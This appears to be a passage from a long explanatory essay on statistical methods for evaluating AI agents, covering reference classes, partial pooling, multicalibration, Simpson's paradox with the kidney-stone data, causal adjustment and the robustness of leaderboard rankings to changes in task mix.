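A fact about how someone made a measurement can also define a reference class. Suppose a laboratory tosses a fair coin to choose between two devices. Their standard deviations are 1 and 10, so their variances are 1 and 100, which average 50.5. The laboratory measures something once, knows which device it used, and must decide whether to report that device's variance or the average.

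The example comes from Cox (1958), *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, where a coin toss determines which of two populations with different variances is sampled. Cox (2006) lists it as "Two measuring instruments".

A client deciding whether to send the laboratory thousands of samples should use 50.5, which will be the average squared error over all of them. So should a client who never learns which device produced a reading. But someone who has one reading and knows the device should use that device's variance, because 50.5 is about fifty times the precise device's variance and about half the imprecise one's. Knowing the device gives no information about the quantity being measured, so using that knowledge can't bias the answer.

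Cox shows the conflict more clearly with a test of whether the quantity is above zero. The laboratory wants false alarms at most 5% of the time. It could apply the 5% limit to each device, which puts the thresholds at about 1.64 for the precise device and 16.4 for the imprecise one. Or it could apply the limit only to the overall rate and use thresholds of 5 and 12.8. The precise device then gives almost no false alarms and the imprecise one gives them 10% of the time, which still averages 5%. If the true value is 10, the second option raises the overall chance of detecting it from 63% to 69%.

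Cox accepts the overall test for someone who wants a rule with stated long-run properties, though he doubts that those properties are sensible to want. He calls the test "surely no good" for learning from the data in hand. Someone with a reading from the imprecise device would face a 10% false-alarm rate because other people got readings from the precise one.

The conflict arises because the limit applies to the overall rate, so the rule for one device restricts the choice of rule for the other. The cap on refusals linked requests at the second shop in the same way. If the laboratory minimised expected loss instead, the best overall rule would also be best for each device.

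Agent evaluations often use several kinds of check. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, all 43 unsuccessful search runs first failed a check made by a language model. In the other three categories, fixed checks such as timeouts and counts of tool calls caused nearly all the failures. Differences between the categories' success rates may therefore partly reflect how strict each kind of check is. An average error rate for the graders would hide this, so evaluators should report the accuracy of each kind of check separately.

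### What narrow groups cost

Ten yes-or-no details divide requests into as many as 1,024 groups. An evaluator with 1,000 test runs would have about one run per group.

Small groups also produce false alarms. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time on every kind of request, and the evaluator runs four trials in each of 100 groups. About 19 groups will have at least one failure, and therefore an observed failure rate of 25% or more.

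Statisticians often use *partial pooling*, which combines a group's own results with the rate in a wider class. Suppose the agent fails 3 of 4 trials on requests paid with gift cards, while its general failure rate is 5%. The evaluator decides that the general rate is worth 20 trials, which would include one failure. The estimate for gift cards is then (3 + 1) / (4 + 20), or about 17%. In general it is

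(x + m × r) / (n + m)

where x is the number of failures in n trials, r is the wider rate and m is the number of trials it is worth. The group's own results count for more as they accumulate.

| Failures on gift-card requests | Raw rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 17% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 52% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 72% |

The right value of m depends on how much the groups really differ. It should be large if earlier tests found similar rates in every group, and small if the rates varied widely.

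Partial pooling can hide a serious problem in a small group. If the agent really failed only 5% of gift-card requests, three or more failures in four trials would happen about once in 2,000 attempts. Unless the evaluator found this group by searching through thousands of groups, it makes sense to run more gift-card trials before relying on the 17% estimate.

This method also requires the evaluator to choose a reference class to borrow from. If most gift-card requests carry a fraud flag, the evaluator might borrow from flagged requests instead of all requests. If the agent fails on 30% of flagged requests, and that rate again counts as 20 trials, the estimate becomes (3 + 6) / 24, or about 38%.

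### Why nobody can promise accuracy for every case

An evaluator might want a guarantee for each case, not just an average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as by 10 to 15 units. The doctor's ranges have 95% *marginal coverage* if they contain the true result for 95% of all patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients. *Conditional coverage* requires the ranges to contain the true result for 95% of the patients with each set of characteristics.

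One standard method achieves marginal coverage without assumptions about the shape of the data. The doctor makes predictions for patients whose results are already known but who were not used to fit the model, and measures the errors. With n such patients, the margin around each new prediction is the kth smallest error, where k is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.

The method can't be extended to every value of a continuous feature such as weight or price. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that a method with guaranteed conditional coverage for every possible distribution must usually give infinitely long ranges at such values. When the task is to predict a category, the prediction must include each category with at least the promised probability, so the prediction for an agent's run usually includes both success and failure.

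The reason is that the data contain no repeated cases. Suppose an evaluator wants to predict how long an agent will take to handle a refund of exactly $83.17, and no test case had that amount. Runs with refunds of $83.20 help only if similar amounts take similar times. That assumption is usually sensible, but the guarantee was supposed to hold without it.

Barber and colleagues then try a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that includes at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. But the ranges become very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions. The requirement is hard to meet because it applies to every group of that size, including groups that nobody would think of or care about.

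A fixed list of groups avoids this. Vovk shows that applying the standard method separately within each category guarantees coverage in each one. To show why this matters, he gives the example of a method with an error rate of 10% for men and 0% for women, whose overall rate of 5% might satisfy neither. Separate categories again require more data. A 95% range needs at least 19 known cases in a category. With only 18, the method calls for the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so it gives an infinite range.

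### When two models disagree

Hospitals, insurers and AI developers make predictions about thousands of cases. Roth and Tolbert argue that these large numbers reduce the problem of choosing a reference class arbitrarily. Two models might seem to fit the evidence equally well while disagreeing about a large share of people, but the people they disagree about form a class on which someone can test both models.

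Suppose two models predict the chance that the refund agent will mishandle each request. For one request in ten, model A's prediction is 20 percentage points higher than model B's. Across this class of requests, model A's predictions average 30% and model B's average 10%. The evaluator checks a large sample of the class and finds that the agent mishandled 12%, so model A is 18 points too high and model B is 2 points too low. Whatever the rate had been, at least one model would have been off by at least 10 points, because their averages are 20 points apart.

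The evaluator can now lower model A's predictions in that class by 18 points. This reduces the model's mean squared error over all requests by 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003. If the models still disagree somewhere, the evaluator repeats the test there. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least some minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process ends. It ends only when the two models nearly agree on nearly all cases.

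Roth and Tolbert calculate that, for models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases would be enough for the models to agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The same formula gives about 3,000 cases for agreement to within 10 points on 90% of cases. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only the rough scale. A busy refund desk could collect either number of cases from its own records, but few evaluators could pay for 34,000 long agent runs.

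Two models can agree and still both be wrong about smaller groups. In Vovk's example, two models that both predicted a 5% error rate for everyone would agree but miss the difference between men and women. The evaluator also needs a list of groups to check the models on.

### Multicalibration

A model is *consistent* with a class if its average prediction there is within some tolerance ε of the observed rate. It is *multicalibrated* with respect to a list of classes if it is consistent with all of them. The classes can overlap, and they can depend on the model's own predictions, as in "gift-card requests that the model gives a 20% chance of failure". Ordinary calibration groups cases only by prediction, for example to check whether the agent fails on 20% of all requests given a 20% chance of failure.

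Grouping cases by topic can hide prediction errors that cancel out. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, predicted whether a language model's answers were correct, after calibrating the predictions by topic. Among computer-security answers with predictions of 70–80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

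Adding groups based on the written reasoning reduced the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for including a group. A group such as medical questions is *externally important* because people need accurate predictions for it, regardless of what the data show. A group based on reasoning is *internally important* if it reveals errors that don't show up in the other groups.

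Roth and Tolbert report that the amount of data needed grows slowly (logarithmically) with the number of classes, but much faster as the rarest class gets rarer. An evaluator can therefore use many large, overlapping groups more easily than a few tiny ones.

Greater accuracy requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that if the list may grow as the tolerance ε shrinks, the data needed grow roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the tolerance then takes about eight times as much data instead of four. If the list stays fixed, the rate is again roughly 1/ε², which is another reason to settle on a short list in advance.

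None of this determines Alfred's probability. Here are three models of who paid at the rodeo.

| | Alfred | Each other scout | Each other Canadian | Each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Model 2 | 67% | 93% | 67% | 1.0% |
| Model 3 | 100% | 89% | 50% | 1.0% |

All three models' predictions average 90% for scouts, 67% for Canadians and 2% for everybody, so each model is consistent with all three classes. Their predictions differ noticeably for only 12 people out of 1,000, too few to choose between them using the disagreement test. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method prevents widespread disagreement between well-tested models but can still leave a single person with very different predictions.

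An evaluator may have good evidence that an agent fails 12% of requests of a given kind, but the same data can't establish that any particular request had a 12% chance of failure.

### Choosing groups before seeing the results

Suppose the shop can afford 1,000 test runs of its refund agent. The evaluator could choose the groups as follows.

1. List the groups that somebody needs a separate answer about, such as flagged requests, refunds above $500 and customers who write in Spanish. Published work often uses short lists of this kind. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) checks predictions of toxicity in 447,998 online comments on 13 groups, defined by whether a comment mentions a particular gender, religion or other identity.
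2. Add groups for which earlier failures or knowledge of the software give a reason to expect a different rate. Gift cards might qualify because the agent has to use a separate payment tool. Write the reason beside each group, and check that the feature is a suitable one to group by, which depends on what causes it.
3. Let the groups overlap. Ten yes-or-no features give 20 groups, with 500 runs in each if the features are evenly split. Add a combination only if there is a reason for it, such as a customer and a rulebook in different languages.
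4. Calculate how many runs each group needs. Estimating a failure rate near 5% to within about 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 200. If an important group would get only 30, run extra cases from it and choose its weight in the overall score separately. If the group is less important, merge it with a similar one.
5. Decide which wider class each small group will borrow from and how many trials that class is worth. Publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.
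6. Record who or what grades each run. If different groups have different graders, have each grader mark some of the same runs.
7. Set aside half the runs in each group. Search the first half for unexpected patterns, and use the second half to test any that turn up.
8. Save the list, with the date, before the first scored run. Label any group added later as an afterthought, and collect fresh runs from it before it affects a decision.

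## When the pooled result and the group results disagree

An evaluator who has chosen sensible groups may find that one agent does better in every group while the other does better overall. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951. The results of one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem have this form. To decide which comparison to trust, the evaluator has to know what determined each case's group.

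### The kidney-stone study

The best-known example comes from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which compared treatments for kidney stones. A treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Treatment A was open surgery. Treatment B was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. Treatment B cost about half as much (£1,861 against £3,500) and succeeded more often overall, but the comparison of success rates changes when the patients are split by stone size.

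| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on small stones and on large ones, but worse overall. The patients had their operations in London hospitals between 1972 and 1985, according to *Confounding*, a commentary on the study. Three quarters of the patients who had open surgery had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Each overall rate is an average of the two group rates, weighted by that treatment's own share of small and large stones:

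A: 0.249 × 93.1% + 0.751 × 73.0% = 78.0%

B: 0.771 × 86.7% + 0.229 × 68.8% = 82.6%

Large stones are harder to treat by either method, so treatment A's overall rate suffers from its harder patients.

Depending on the mix of patients, A's overall success rate could be anywhere from 73% to 93%, and B's from 69% to 87%. A reversal is possible because these ranges overlap. If A had succeeded with more than 87% of large stones, no mix of patients could have put B ahead. A reversal is also impossible if both treatments get the same share of large stones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains.

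The encyclopedia cites simulations in which reversals occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. Real logs are less random because doctors and managers choose who gets the hard cases.

### Two agents and the adjustment formula

Suppose the rows of the table are two AI agents and the columns are easy and hard tasks. A manager reads each task before assigning it and sends most of the hard ones to agent A, which she trusts more. Agent A then has the lower overall success rate because she trusted it with the harder tasks.

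The manager wants to know how often each agent would succeed if it handled all 700 tasks. Write S for success, a for the agent and d for the difficulty. The observed rate is

P(S | a) = Σ_d P(S | a, d) × P(d | a)

Giving every task to agent a is an intervention, written do(a) as before. It doesn't change how hard the tasks are, so the mix of difficulties becomes P(d), the mix among all 700 tasks, instead of P(d | a). Suppose also that nothing besides difficulty influenced both the manager's choice of agent and the chance of success. Agent a's success rate on all the hard tasks would then match its rate on the hard tasks it actually received, and likewise for the easy ones. Together, these two steps give the *adjustment formula*:

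P(S | do(a)) = Σ_d P(S | a, d) × P(d)

Of the 700 tasks, 357 are easy, or 51%.

A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%

B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

The two agents have almost exactly swapped scores, and the manager should prefer A.

Changes in task difficulty can also mislead someone who tracks a single agent over time. In the encyclopedia's baseball example, batters have been striking out more often because pitchers now throw difficult pitches more often, even though batters have become better at hitting those pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones. Similarly, an agent's success rate may fall after an upgrade if users start trusting it with harder work.

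Doctors face a related problem when they raise a drug's dose until it works. Patients who respond poorly end up with the highest doses, so high doses appear to work less well. Similarly, an evaluator who lets an agent keep trying until it succeeds will probably find that runs with more attempts fail more often, but that doesn't show that extra attempts do harm.

### When the agent affects the group

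In another example, the numbers are the same but the columns mean something different. The shop assigns 700 refund requests to the two agents at random and logs whether each customer stayed calm. Agent A kept 87 of its 350 customers calm, while agent B kept 270 of its 350 calm. Agent A resolved a higher share of requests from both calm customers (93% against 87%) and upset customers (73% against 69%), but B resolved a higher share overall.

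The shop should install B. Random assignment gave both agents similar customers, so the pooled rates, 78% for A and 83% for B, are a fair comparison. The adjustment formula would again give A the higher score, but only because it uses 51% as the share of A's customers who stay calm, when the true share is 25%. Upsetting customers is one of the ways A fails, and grouping by calmness removes that failure from its score.

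The grouped figures may still interest engineers because they suggest that an agent that calmed customers as well as B and then handled them as well as A would resolve 88.5% of requests. This estimate may be wrong, because A's lead within each group could come from the customers in it. Those who stay calm with A may be unusually patient, while B's calm customers include many whom A would have upset.

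Sometimes the evaluator wants to exclude an indirect effect. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Researchers found no bias towards men in the individual departments. The overall gap arose because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. An applicant's gender may influence the choice of department, much as an agent influences a customer's mood. Grouping by department is still right for judging whether departments treat their own applicants fairly, but not for measuring the total effect of gender on a person's chance of admission, which includes any effect through the choice of department.

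An agent can also change the groups by changing how it labels tasks. Suppose two agents face the same three kinds of task in equal numbers, and both succeed on 90% of the first kind, 70% of the second and 50% of the third. Agent A rates the second kind as easy, while agent B rates it as hard.

| | Tasks rated easy | Tasks rated hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Agent B | 90% | 60% | 70% |

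Agent B appears to be 10 points better in both groups, although the agents perform identically. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) calls this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Between 1992 and 2002, average verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, also fell among students at every grade average but rose overall from 501 to 516. Schools had begun to give higher grades, which moved the best students at each level into the one above.

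### Why the numbers can't decide

The table favours agent A if the columns are easy and hard tasks, and agent B if they are calm and upset customers. No statistical test could tell these cases apart, because the numbers are identical. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, made this point with two examples. In the first, doctors give a treatment to men and women. The treatment can't change a patient's sex, so the separate results are the right ones to use. In the second, the "treatment" is a plant's colour, which affects how tall the plant grows. Part of colour's effect therefore comes through height, so the combined results are right.

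Lindley and Novick explained the difference through *exchangeability*, or whether a new case is interchangeable with the cases in the data. They avoided causal language because they thought nobody had defined causes well enough. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argues that they relied on causal reasoning all along, and reports that Lindley later regretted avoiding causal language.

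Pearl's own answer uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Some paths from the agent to success follow the arrows all the way, and these carry the agent's effect. Others have an arrow pointing into the agent. Pearl calls these *back-door* paths, and they can make an agent look better or worse without any effect of its own. According to the *back-door criterion*, an evaluator can compare agents fairly within groups defined by some set of variables if

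1. the agent affects none of these variables, and
2. they block every back-door path between the agent and success.

When the manager assigns tasks by difficulty, the diagram contains the path agent ← difficulty → success. Grouping by difficulty blocks this path, so the adjustment formula gives the right answer. When the shop assigns requests at random, no arrow points into the agent, so there is no back-door path to block. Grouping by calmness fails the first condition of the back-door criterion because the agent affects calmness, as the path agent → calmness → success shows.

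Sometimes neither the pooled comparison nor the one within groups is right. If the manager also sent her most impatient customers to agent A and kept no record of it, adjusting for difficulty would block one back-door path but leave another open. Random assignment removes both paths, as does running both agents on copies of the same tasks, which evaluators can do far more easily than surgeons can.

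Even when both agents get the same mix of tasks, the pooled result can differ from the group results on some measures. Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, agent B succeeds on 50% and 10%, and both get equal numbers of each. The difference in success rates is 40 points in each group and overall. But the *odds ratio*, which divides one agent's odds of success by the other's, is 9 in each group and 5.4 overall. According to the encyclopedia, random assignment doesn't prevent such gaps for odds ratios, so differences in success rates are the safer choice.

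### Selection effects

Grouping conversations by length can also make two equally good agents look different. Suppose each agent handles 500 easy requests and 500 hard ones, and resolves 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Agent A writes briefly, so only its hard requests lead to long conversations. Agent B writes at length, so all its conversations are long.

| | Long conversations | Short conversations | All |
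|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 250 of 500 (50%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Agent B | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | None | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

If supervisors review only long conversations, agent B appears to be 20 points better. Both the agent and the request affect a conversation's length, which makes length a *collider*. Pearl uses two independent coin flips to illustrate the effect of selecting on a collider. If we know that at least one coin landed tails and then learn that the first landed heads, we can conclude that the second landed tails. Similarly, if the brief agent had a long conversation, the request must have been hard.

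A collider blocks its path until someone groups by it or selects on it. The supervisors can avoid the error by reviewing a random sample of all conversations. If they have only the long conversations but know how hard each request was, they can compare the agents on the hard requests alone, where both resolve 50%.

Grouping requests only by facts recorded before the agent acts doesn't rule out colliders. Suppose a shop puts a priority tag on every request that comes from a premium customer or involves a complicated product. It sends premium customers to agent A and the rest to agent B. Half of each agent's requests involve a complicated product, and both agents resolve 90% of simple requests and 50% of complicated ones, so both resolve 70% overall. But all of agent A's requests are tagged, while agent B's tagged requests are all complicated, so agent A resolves 70% of its tagged requests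 and agent B resolves 50%. The pooled comparison is right because the agents do equally well on each kind of request.

Adding variables doesn't always bring the evaluator closer to the truth. Pearl describes a diagram in which grouping by five variables, one after another, can reverse the result each time, and the right answer alternates between the coarser table and the finer one. He imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades again when the comparison also adjusts for parents' income.

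### What the sure-thing principle requires

The sure-thing principle seems to favour agent A in every version of the table. If A is better with both calm and upset customers, then it arguably shouldn't matter that nobody knows in advance which kind will turn up.

In 1972 the statistician Colin Blyth turned this question into a betting game, which Pearl describes. In a version using the kidney-stone data, a bettor picks treatment A or B, draws records at random until one shows that treatment, and wins a dollar if that patient's treatment succeeded. A bettor who knew in advance whether the record would show a small or a large stone would choose A in either case. But a bettor who doesn't know the stone's size should choose B, which wins 83% of the time instead of 78%.

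The bettor's choice changes the chance of drawing a small stone, which is 25% under A and 77% under B. Pearl's causal version of the principle applies only if the choice doesn't change such chances. It applies to a surgeon deciding how to treat a patient, because the operation doesn't affect how large the stone was. The surgeon should therefore choose A (if cost and risk don't matter), while the bettor should choose B. If the shop installs an agent that upsets customers, a smaller share of them will be calm, so the shop can't use the principle to justify preferring that agent.

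Blyth recalled in 2015 that Savage was concerned about the game at first but later denied that it was a counterexample. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey offered a simpler case by changing Savage's story of the businessman. In Jeffrey's version, the election is for mayor, and buying the property would help a candidate who would be a disaster for the city. The businessman would buy if he already knew who had won, whichever candidate it was, but he may have good reason not to buy before the vote.

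Jeffrey proposed using the principle only where acts and states are statistically independent. Pearl thinks this excludes too many cases. In the hospital data, stone size and treatment are strongly associated because doctors considered size when choosing treatments, but the surgeon's reasoning is still sound.

### Objections to the causal answer

Pearl considers the paradox resolved, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing debate. Timothy Armistead argues that a third variable can carry important information even if it causes nothing, for instance about how researchers ran a study or about a factor they didn't measure. He would examine any reversal carefully before accepting either set of results, because neither may be trustworthy, or both may be useful. The refund desk supports part of this, since only the grouped data show that agent A upsets three quarters of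 its customers. But the shop still has to install one agent, and to choose, it needs to know whether the agent affects the grouping variable.

Other critics dispute Pearl's account of why people find reversals surprising. He thinks people read the percentages as effects, and a treatment that helps both men and women can't harm people overall unless it changes how many there are of each. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reply that reversals are just as surprising with coloured marbles in two bags, where no causation is involved. When they asked university students whether an ordering of ratios that holds in each of two groups must also hold when the groups are combined, only 12% answered correctly. They treat what to do about a reversal as a separate question and offer no general rule for it, so their objection does not refute the back-door criterion.

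*Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* (Dong, Cai and Zhao, 2024) questions whether causal diagrams explain every case. A more practical difficulty is that small samples can produce chance reversals that don't reflect any causal structure. Even the classic kidney stone example is less certain than people usually suppose. After adjustment for stone size, treatment A (open surgery) leads by about 5 points, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 12. Treatment B's pooled lead of 5 points is equally uncertain. The data show that stone size distorts the pooled comparison, but they don't firmly establish that open surgery was better.

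The diagram is also an assumption. Two evaluators who draw different arrows can reach opposite conclusions from the same log, and they may not be able to tell from the log who is right. Drawing the diagrams at least lets them see what they disagree about, such as whether the manager looked at anything besides difficulty, and they can ask her.

### Bias spillover in language models

Pooling can also hide harm without any reversal. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) studied whether training a language model to be fairer about gender makes it less fair about other things, an effect called *bias spillover*. They used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is "not answerable". For example, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must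 say who is a good teacher without any further information. The other half give enough facts to identify the right person.

The researchers trained three small models on 3,847 of the gender questions, using a method that makes a model favour a right answer over a wrong one. They then tested the models on the other topics. With all questions pooled, accuracy rose on every topic in every model. The results for physical appearance were as follows:

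| | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

After training, all three models answered more ambiguous questions wrongly, by picking out a person without evidence. Llama became significantly less accurate on these questions when they concerned sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) or disability (by 4.0 points).

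Paraschou and colleagues connect this pattern with Simpson's paradox, but in a strict reversal every group moves against the total. Here accuracy fell on the ambiguous questions and rose by more on the others. The overall gain depends on BBQ's even split between the two kinds of question. If more than about 59% of the questions about appearance had been ambiguous, Llama's overall accuracy on them would have fallen.

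Ambiguity is a suitable variable to group by because it was fixed in the benchmark before anyone trained the models. Training did change another variable that affects the scores, which is whether an answer is in a valid format. Mistral's published percentages match its published counts only if invalid answers are left out. Before training, 105 of Mistral's 1,576 answers about appearance were invalid, and afterwards only one was. Counting invalid answers as wrong increases Mistral's overall gain from 6.5 points to 11 and reduces its loss on ambiguous questions from 11 points to about 7.6. The other two models gave valid answers to all the ambiguous questions about appearance, so their results on those questions stay the same.

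The cause of the loss is less clear. The models were trained and tested on questions in nearly the same format, and Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the format. Training another copy of each model on unrelated questions in that format would help show whether the gender content caused the loss.

### Testing each logged variable

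An evaluator who wants to choose between two agents can ask four questions about every variable in the log.

1. Would its value have been the same if the other agent had handled the case? If not, don't group by it.
2. Did it influence which agent got the case, and does it also affect success? If so, group by it and apply the adjustment formula.
3. If it influenced neither, do separate causes of the assignment and of success both affect it, as with the priority tag? If so, leave it out, or group by one of those causes as well.
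4. Does it determine whether a run gets a score? If so, score the missing runs too, or a random sample of them.

For the refund desk, the answers might look like this.

| Logged variable | Could the agent change it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the item | No | Group by it if it influenced the assignment |
| Difficulty, rated by a person before assignment | No | Group by it if it influenced the assignment |
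| Difficulty, rated by the agent | Yes | Have one person or program rate every request instead |
| Customer's mood in the first message | No, if the customer wrote it before meeting the agent | Group by it if it influenced the assignment |
| Customer's mood at the end | Yes | Pool the cases, and report the mood as a separate result |
| Number of messages | Yes | Don't group by it or use it to choose runs for review |
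| Valid format of the answer | Yes | Count invalid answers as failures |
| Priority tag | No | Find out what determines it before grouping |

If nobody knows how the shop chose an agent for each request, the evaluator should assign new requests to agents at random. Detecting a 5-point difference between agents that succeed about 80% of the time usually takes about 1,000 requests per agent.

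## Which mix of cases to use when comparing agents

Running two agents on the same tasks avoids the distortion that arises when a manager sends most of the hard tasks to one of them. But the evaluator still has to decide how much each kind of task should count. If each agent is better at some kinds of task, the weights determine which one scores higher overall.

### Stating the target mix

Suppose a shop sells clothes and electronics and tests two refund agents on requests for both. The table shows how often each agent succeeds, first for each product type and then for three possible mixes.

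| | Clothes | Electronics | 70% clothes | 60% clothes | 50% clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 70% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| Agent B | 86% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| A's lead | +4 | −6 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A target mix should be described precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it. "70% clothes" could refer to the number of requests or to the money at stake. If clothes make up 70% of requests, and the average refund is $60 for clothes and $300 for electronics, then clothes account for only 32% of refund dollars. Agent A leads by 1 point when requests are weighted equally, but agent B leads by almost 3 points when they are weighted by refund amount. The description should also give the period it covers and the source of the shares, ideally a sample of real traffic.

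The test set can have a different mix of cases from the target. For example, the evaluator can run 500 requests of each kind and then use the adjustment formula to weight the results by the target shares. Statisticians call this *direct standardization*. Equal weights may suit a public leaderboard whose readers have very different needs.

### Checking common support

Reweighting can't supply missing results. Suppose jewellery makes up 5% of the shop's requests, and nobody has tested agent B on it. B's success rate on jewellery could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall score could lie anywhere in a 5-point range, which is much wider than A's 1-point lead.

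The *common support* of the compared agents is the set of groups for which all of them have results. If the target mix includes a group outside it, such as jewellery when B has no jewellery results, it is best to run the missing cases. Otherwise, the evaluator can leave jewellery out and say that the score covers only clothes and electronics, or assume that B handles jewellery as well as it handles some similar product. That assumption allows a score for the whole target mix, but part of the score is a guess.

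Common support shrinks as a leaderboard grows, because a group must be dropped from a comparison of all the agents if even one agent has no runs in it. Comparing two agents at a time keeps more of the data. A group counts as supported even if each agent has only one run in it, so the evaluator should also check that each agent has enough runs in the group to estimate a rate.

### Huang's procedure

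Huang combines these checks into a procedure for deciding whether published results show that one agent is better than another.

1. State the estimand: which configurations are competing, over what target mix, and who or what decides whether a run succeeded. Also state the smallest lead that matters in practice, which is called the margin.
2. Check that the target mix lies within the agents' common support.
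3. Calculate each agent's success rate on the original mix and on the target mix.
4. Calculate an interval for the difference between the agents. Huang uses the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and records how much the difference varies.
5. If both experts and an automatic judge graded the runs, check whether they pick the same winner.
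6. Calculate how far the target mix would have to change before the leader lost its lead.
7. Report every problem found, and label the comparison by the first that applies.

A comparison is labeled "unsupported" if the data don't cover the target mix, and "verifier-sensitive" if experts and the automatic judge disagree about the winner. The next label is "underpowered", which applies if the interval includes zero or the lead is smaller than the margin. A comparison is "target-sensitive" if the target mix clearly reverses the published ranking or clearly changes the lead by more than the margin. If none of these labels applies, the comparison is "stable".

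Huang uses a margin of 2 percentage points when nobody has worked out what a better agent would be worth. A shop could set a better margin by calculating how many extra successes would cover the cost of switching.

If the shop's test contained 700 requests for clothes and 300 for electronics, and the two agents' results were unrelated, the 95% interval for A's 1-point lead would run from about −2.2 to +4.2. The comparison is therefore underpowered. With ten times as many requests, the interval would barely include zero. But "underpowered" is a slightly misleading name for some of these cases, because a 1-point lead would still be below the margin however much data the shop collected.

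### The sign-flip radius

The *sign-flip radius* is the smallest change in the weights that removes an agent's lead. At the shop, the lead is

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point

Moving 1 percentage point of weight from clothes to electronics reduces agent A's lead by 0.1 points. Its advantage on clothes adds 0.04 points less, and its disadvantage on electronics subtracts 0.06 points more. The lead reaches zero after 10 percentage points have moved, when the mix is 60% clothes and 40% electronics.

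Huang measures the change with the *L1 distance*, the sum of how much each weight moved, ignoring signs. Clothes lost 0.1 and electronics gained 0.1, so the radius is 0.2. An L1 radius is always twice the share of cases that moved, so a radius of 0.25 means 12.5% of cases changed groups.

With more than two groups, the cheapest way to remove a lead is to take weight from the group where the leader does best and give it to the group where it does worst. If the first group has enough weight to give, the share that must move is

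lead ÷ (largest gap − smallest gap)

For the shop, this is 1 ÷ (4 − (−6)), or 0.1. If the leader is ahead in every group, it stays ahead under any mix, so the radius is infinite.

The evaluator can also find the mixes for which the choice of agent matters. Agent A leads by at least 2 points if clothes make up 80% or more of requests, and B leads by at least 2 if they make up 40% or less. A shop that expects a share in between can choose the cheaper agent.

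Anyone who reports a radius should also say which changes are likely. Electronics could easily rise by 10 points at a shop that starts selling phones, but the same shift at a clothes shop would be surprising. The radius calculation also uses the success rates as if they were exact. If B's advantage on electronics were really 2 points instead of 6, A's lead would be 2.2 points, and A would stay ahead until 37 points of weight had moved.

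### Undecided ranks on public leaderboards

Huang first tested the procedure on simulated agents whose true success rates were known. In each of five situations, it gave the right label in 96% to 100% of 300 trials. A simpler rule, which labeled a comparison target-sensitive whenever the estimated lead moved enough, mislabeled 47 of 300 stable comparisons. Reweighting makes small samples noisier, so the estimated lead can move by chance.

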